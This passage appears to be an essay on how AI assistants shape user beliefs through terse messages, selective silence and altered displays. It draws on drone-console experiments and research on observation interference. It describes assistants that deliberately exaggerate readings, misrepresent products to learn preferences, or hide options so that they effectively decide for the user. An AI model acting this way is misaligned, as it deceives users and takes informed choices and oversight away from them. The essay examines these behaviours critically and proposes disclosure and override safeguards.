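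Suppose the objects include a red square and a red circle, and the message is "red". Like the pragmatic listener in RSA, someone who expects a helpful speaker should favour the square, since ChatGPT could have said "circle" for the circle. Participants divided 100 points among the objects to show how likely each was:

| Supposed speaker | Average points for the intended object |
|---|---|
| An adult | 70.8 |
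| ChatGPT | 60.4 |
| A four-year-old child | 56.8 |

Someone who took the message literally would give the square 50 points. The figures for the adult and the child come from an earlier experiment with the same game, so the researchers didn't assign people to the three speakers at random. The difference between ChatGPT and the adult was statistically significant.

Participants didn't seem to consider ChatGPT incapable. After the game, they rated its ability to choose the best word at 4.05 out of 5 on average. Most of those who gave it a 5 had given the intended object very low scores during the game. Mayn and colleagues suggest that some participants understood the reasoning only when the final questions explained it. Others may have thought that ChatGPT could choose its words helpfully but doubted that it would, or felt less motivated to work out what a machine meant.

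Earlier studies found conflicting results on how people treat computer partners. In one study that Mayn and colleagues describe, people took a human partner's point of view into account more than a computer's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal.

That finding fits Das and colleagues' explanation for why short messages succeeded in DroneWorld. The experiment presented the participant and the assistant as partners, both briefed by a fictional "Mission Control". Participants didn't regard the planner as more competent or trustworthy than the fixed-rule assistant. Das and colleagues conclude that they found a setting where people interpret an AI's messages cooperatively, and that this doesn't overturn the ChatGPT result.

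The explanation is plausible but untested, because every DroneWorld participant received the same framing. The tasks also differed, since people in the ChatGPT game had to consider which words the speaker had not used, whereas DroneWorld participants could remember the briefing or look at the display. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling only half the participants that the assistant had heard their briefing.

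If one in five short messages has no effect on the user's beliefs about the wind, the average gain for users like Ruth falls from 0.72 to about 0.40, and the average loss for users like Karl rises from 1.80 to 2.34. To break even, the assistant then needs a probability of about 0.86 that the user expected the fault, instead of 0.71.

A missing click after a short message could mean that Ruth didn't know enough, ignored the message or was too busy. The assistant can distinguish these by comparing her responses to different messages:

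| Problem | Short message about a fault she predicted | Short message about a surprise | Full message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant overrates her knowledge | Usually clicks | Often misses | Usually clicks |
| She ignores short messages | Often misses | Often misses | Usually clicks |
| She is too busy | Often misses | Often misses | Often misses |

If she ignores short messages, the assistant can explain once that they refer to faults from the briefing. If that doesn't help, it should use full messages for her.

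### Altered displays and misleading silence

Reddy and colleagues' assistive state estimation takes the shaping of attention further by altering what users see so that they form truer beliefs. The researchers describe it as a way to "trick" people into reaching the correct estimate, as with the exaggerated tilt indicator in their landing game.

The method depends entirely on the user model. Suppose a pilot reads every tilt as half its real size. The system shows 20° for a real tilt of 10°, so the pilot correctly believes the tilt is 10°. If the pilot later learns to read the indicator accurately, the same display makes them believe the tilt is 20° and overcorrect. Reddy and colleagues assume that the way users update their beliefs stays fixed once assistance begins, though they say that adaptation tends to help in practice. Adaptation may help a user who gets used to the altered display,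 but it wouldn't help a colleague who takes over the controls and reads the indicator literally. On a drone console, the assistant should draw attention to the readings without altering them.

An assistant can also mislead without showing anything false, because people draw conclusions from silence. Suppose Karl gives a probability of 0.2 to a fault at drone 4 and thinks that the assistant would mention one 95% of the time. When it says nothing, he would reasonably lower his estimate to about 0.012. But if the assistant leaves out half of all faults because it assumes he knows about them, the correct figure is 0.11, about nine times his estimate.

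Whether silence misleads Karl in this way depends on what he knows about the assistant. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the person it helps, when each sees only part of the situation. They showed that a person who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs, meaning probabilities that match how often things happen, even if the assistant hides information. If Karl knew that the assistant left out half of all faults, he would arrive at a probability of 0.11. Hiding information would leave him less certain but wouldn't give him false beliefs, which is why Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" rather than deception.

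### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide something

Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and give the person more information. By this definition, an assistant that says only "Wind speed" to make room for a battery warning isn't interfering, because the full message would delay the warning. It would be interfering if it shortened the message that way when it had nothing else to say.

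Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for an assistant to interfere. One is to pass on something that only it knows. In their example, a person asks for a list of available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which ones will work with the person's other software. It can't tell the person directly, so the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal on its own takes information away, but a person who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because every version still on it will work.

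Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference if interference is judged over the whole policy instead of each action separately. They also proved that an assistant that can communicate freely has no need to hide anything for this reason. They add that in practice communication takes people time and effort, and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

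The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose a person has to choose between two computers that both suit ordinary processing. The assistant misrepresents one as built for graphics work to see which type the person prefers, then uses what it learns to make a later choice on the person's behalf. It has no incentive to do this if the person can tell it what they prefer.

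The last reason is that more detail can lead people to make more mistakes. In another example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so the person expects it to be worth 4. The person usually picks the better setting, but makes more mistakes when the difference looks small, as it does when the manual lists the better setting's value as 1.

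| Source | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Summary (expected difference of 4) | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the difference is 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the difference is 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, on average | 86.5% | 3.86 |

With these numbers, the summary prevents most of the mistakes but adds less than 2% to the value, because nearly all the prevented mistakes would have done little harm. Such a small gain is a weak reason to hide anything, and it depends on a particular formula for how people make mistakes. The formula also leaves out the time spent reading a manual, which could be a better reason to prefer the summary.

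Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person could see one quality of each product, and the assistant could see a second quality of some of them and hide any product. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only made the choice worse. The more it knew that the person didn't, the more products it was best to hide. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, effectively making the choice for them, even when the assistant had less information than the person. An assistant that underestimates its user's competence could therefore take decisions away from someone who would have made them well.

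### The case for selective silence

People can't attend to everything, so an assistant that left nothing out would hide some facts among the rest. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, offer a rule for what to omit. Their robot plans a shared task, such as cooking pasta, and tracks what its partner could have seen. If it salts the water while the partner is in another room, the partner will wrongly believe the water is unsalted. The robot speaks only if such a false belief would harm the task, and then looks for the smallest set of messages that prevents the harm. It would mention the salt if the partner was about to add more, but not if the partner had no reason to touch the pot.

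The assistant's silence also removes nothing from the drone console's display. Ruth can still read drone 3's battery level when the assistant doesn't mention it, so an omission is easier to defend there than on a list with missing entries.

Leaving part of the work to the user may even have benefits. Das and colleagues suggest that people become complacent when an assistant does their work for them and distrustful when it does less than it promised. An assistant that leaves out only what the user can supply might avoid both. They present this as a hypothesis, and the DroneWorld participants' comments were too mixed to confirm or refute it.

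### The case against it

The strongest argument for selective silence depends on users understanding the policy, and the available evidence suggests that many wouldn't. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people looked for blocked blood vessels in videos with an AI assistant's help. After working with it, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what kinds of errors it made. The researchers had tuned two of the three versions to make more errors of one kind. Of the 33 people who used those versions and answered a question about this, nine identified the right kind. The drone planner's policy would be even harder to learn, because the same fault can produce a full message, a beep or silence, depending on the planner's estimate of the user.

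Users also can't easily correct omissions they don't know about. Gmytrasiewicz points out that repeated contact can make a self-interested speaker trustworthy. A friend tempted to lie about the weather as a prank may stay honest to avoid being disbelieved later. But this works only if the listener would find out about the lie. Ruth will notice if the assistant reports a fault that doesn't exist, but she may never learn that it left out a fault that happened to cause no harm, in which case she can't correct it.

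Dependence makes undetected omissions more dangerous. Suppose that Ruth, working alone, notices 60% of faults. With an assistant that tells her about 95% of the faults she would otherwise miss, she gradually stops scanning the display and notices only 10% herself. She now misses 4.5% of faults instead of 40%. But if the user model fails for an hour and wrongly represents her as knowing everything, the assistant will stay silent and she will miss 90% of the faults in that hour. These figures are invented, and the DroneWorld sessions, at about 40 minutes, were too short to show whether such a habit develops. The failure is also hard to notice, because the assistant is also silent when it has nothing to report.

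Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere with information and let users override them. The drone assistant could list on the screen every fault it chose not to mention, with its reason, such as "covered in your briefing", without taking up speaking time. A button could switch to full messages for every fault, and a separate signal could show whether the assistant is still receiving data from each drone.

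Ruth won't have time to read the list while two drones are failing, so it can't protect her then. She can read it after the shift and point out the faults she hadn't known about. The assistant can then use her corrections to update its model of her. The assistant shouldn't rely on that model alone for any fault that could destroy a drone. If time is short, it can mention the fault briefly at first, but it should name the drone as soon as the channel is free unless Ruth has already acted on the fault.
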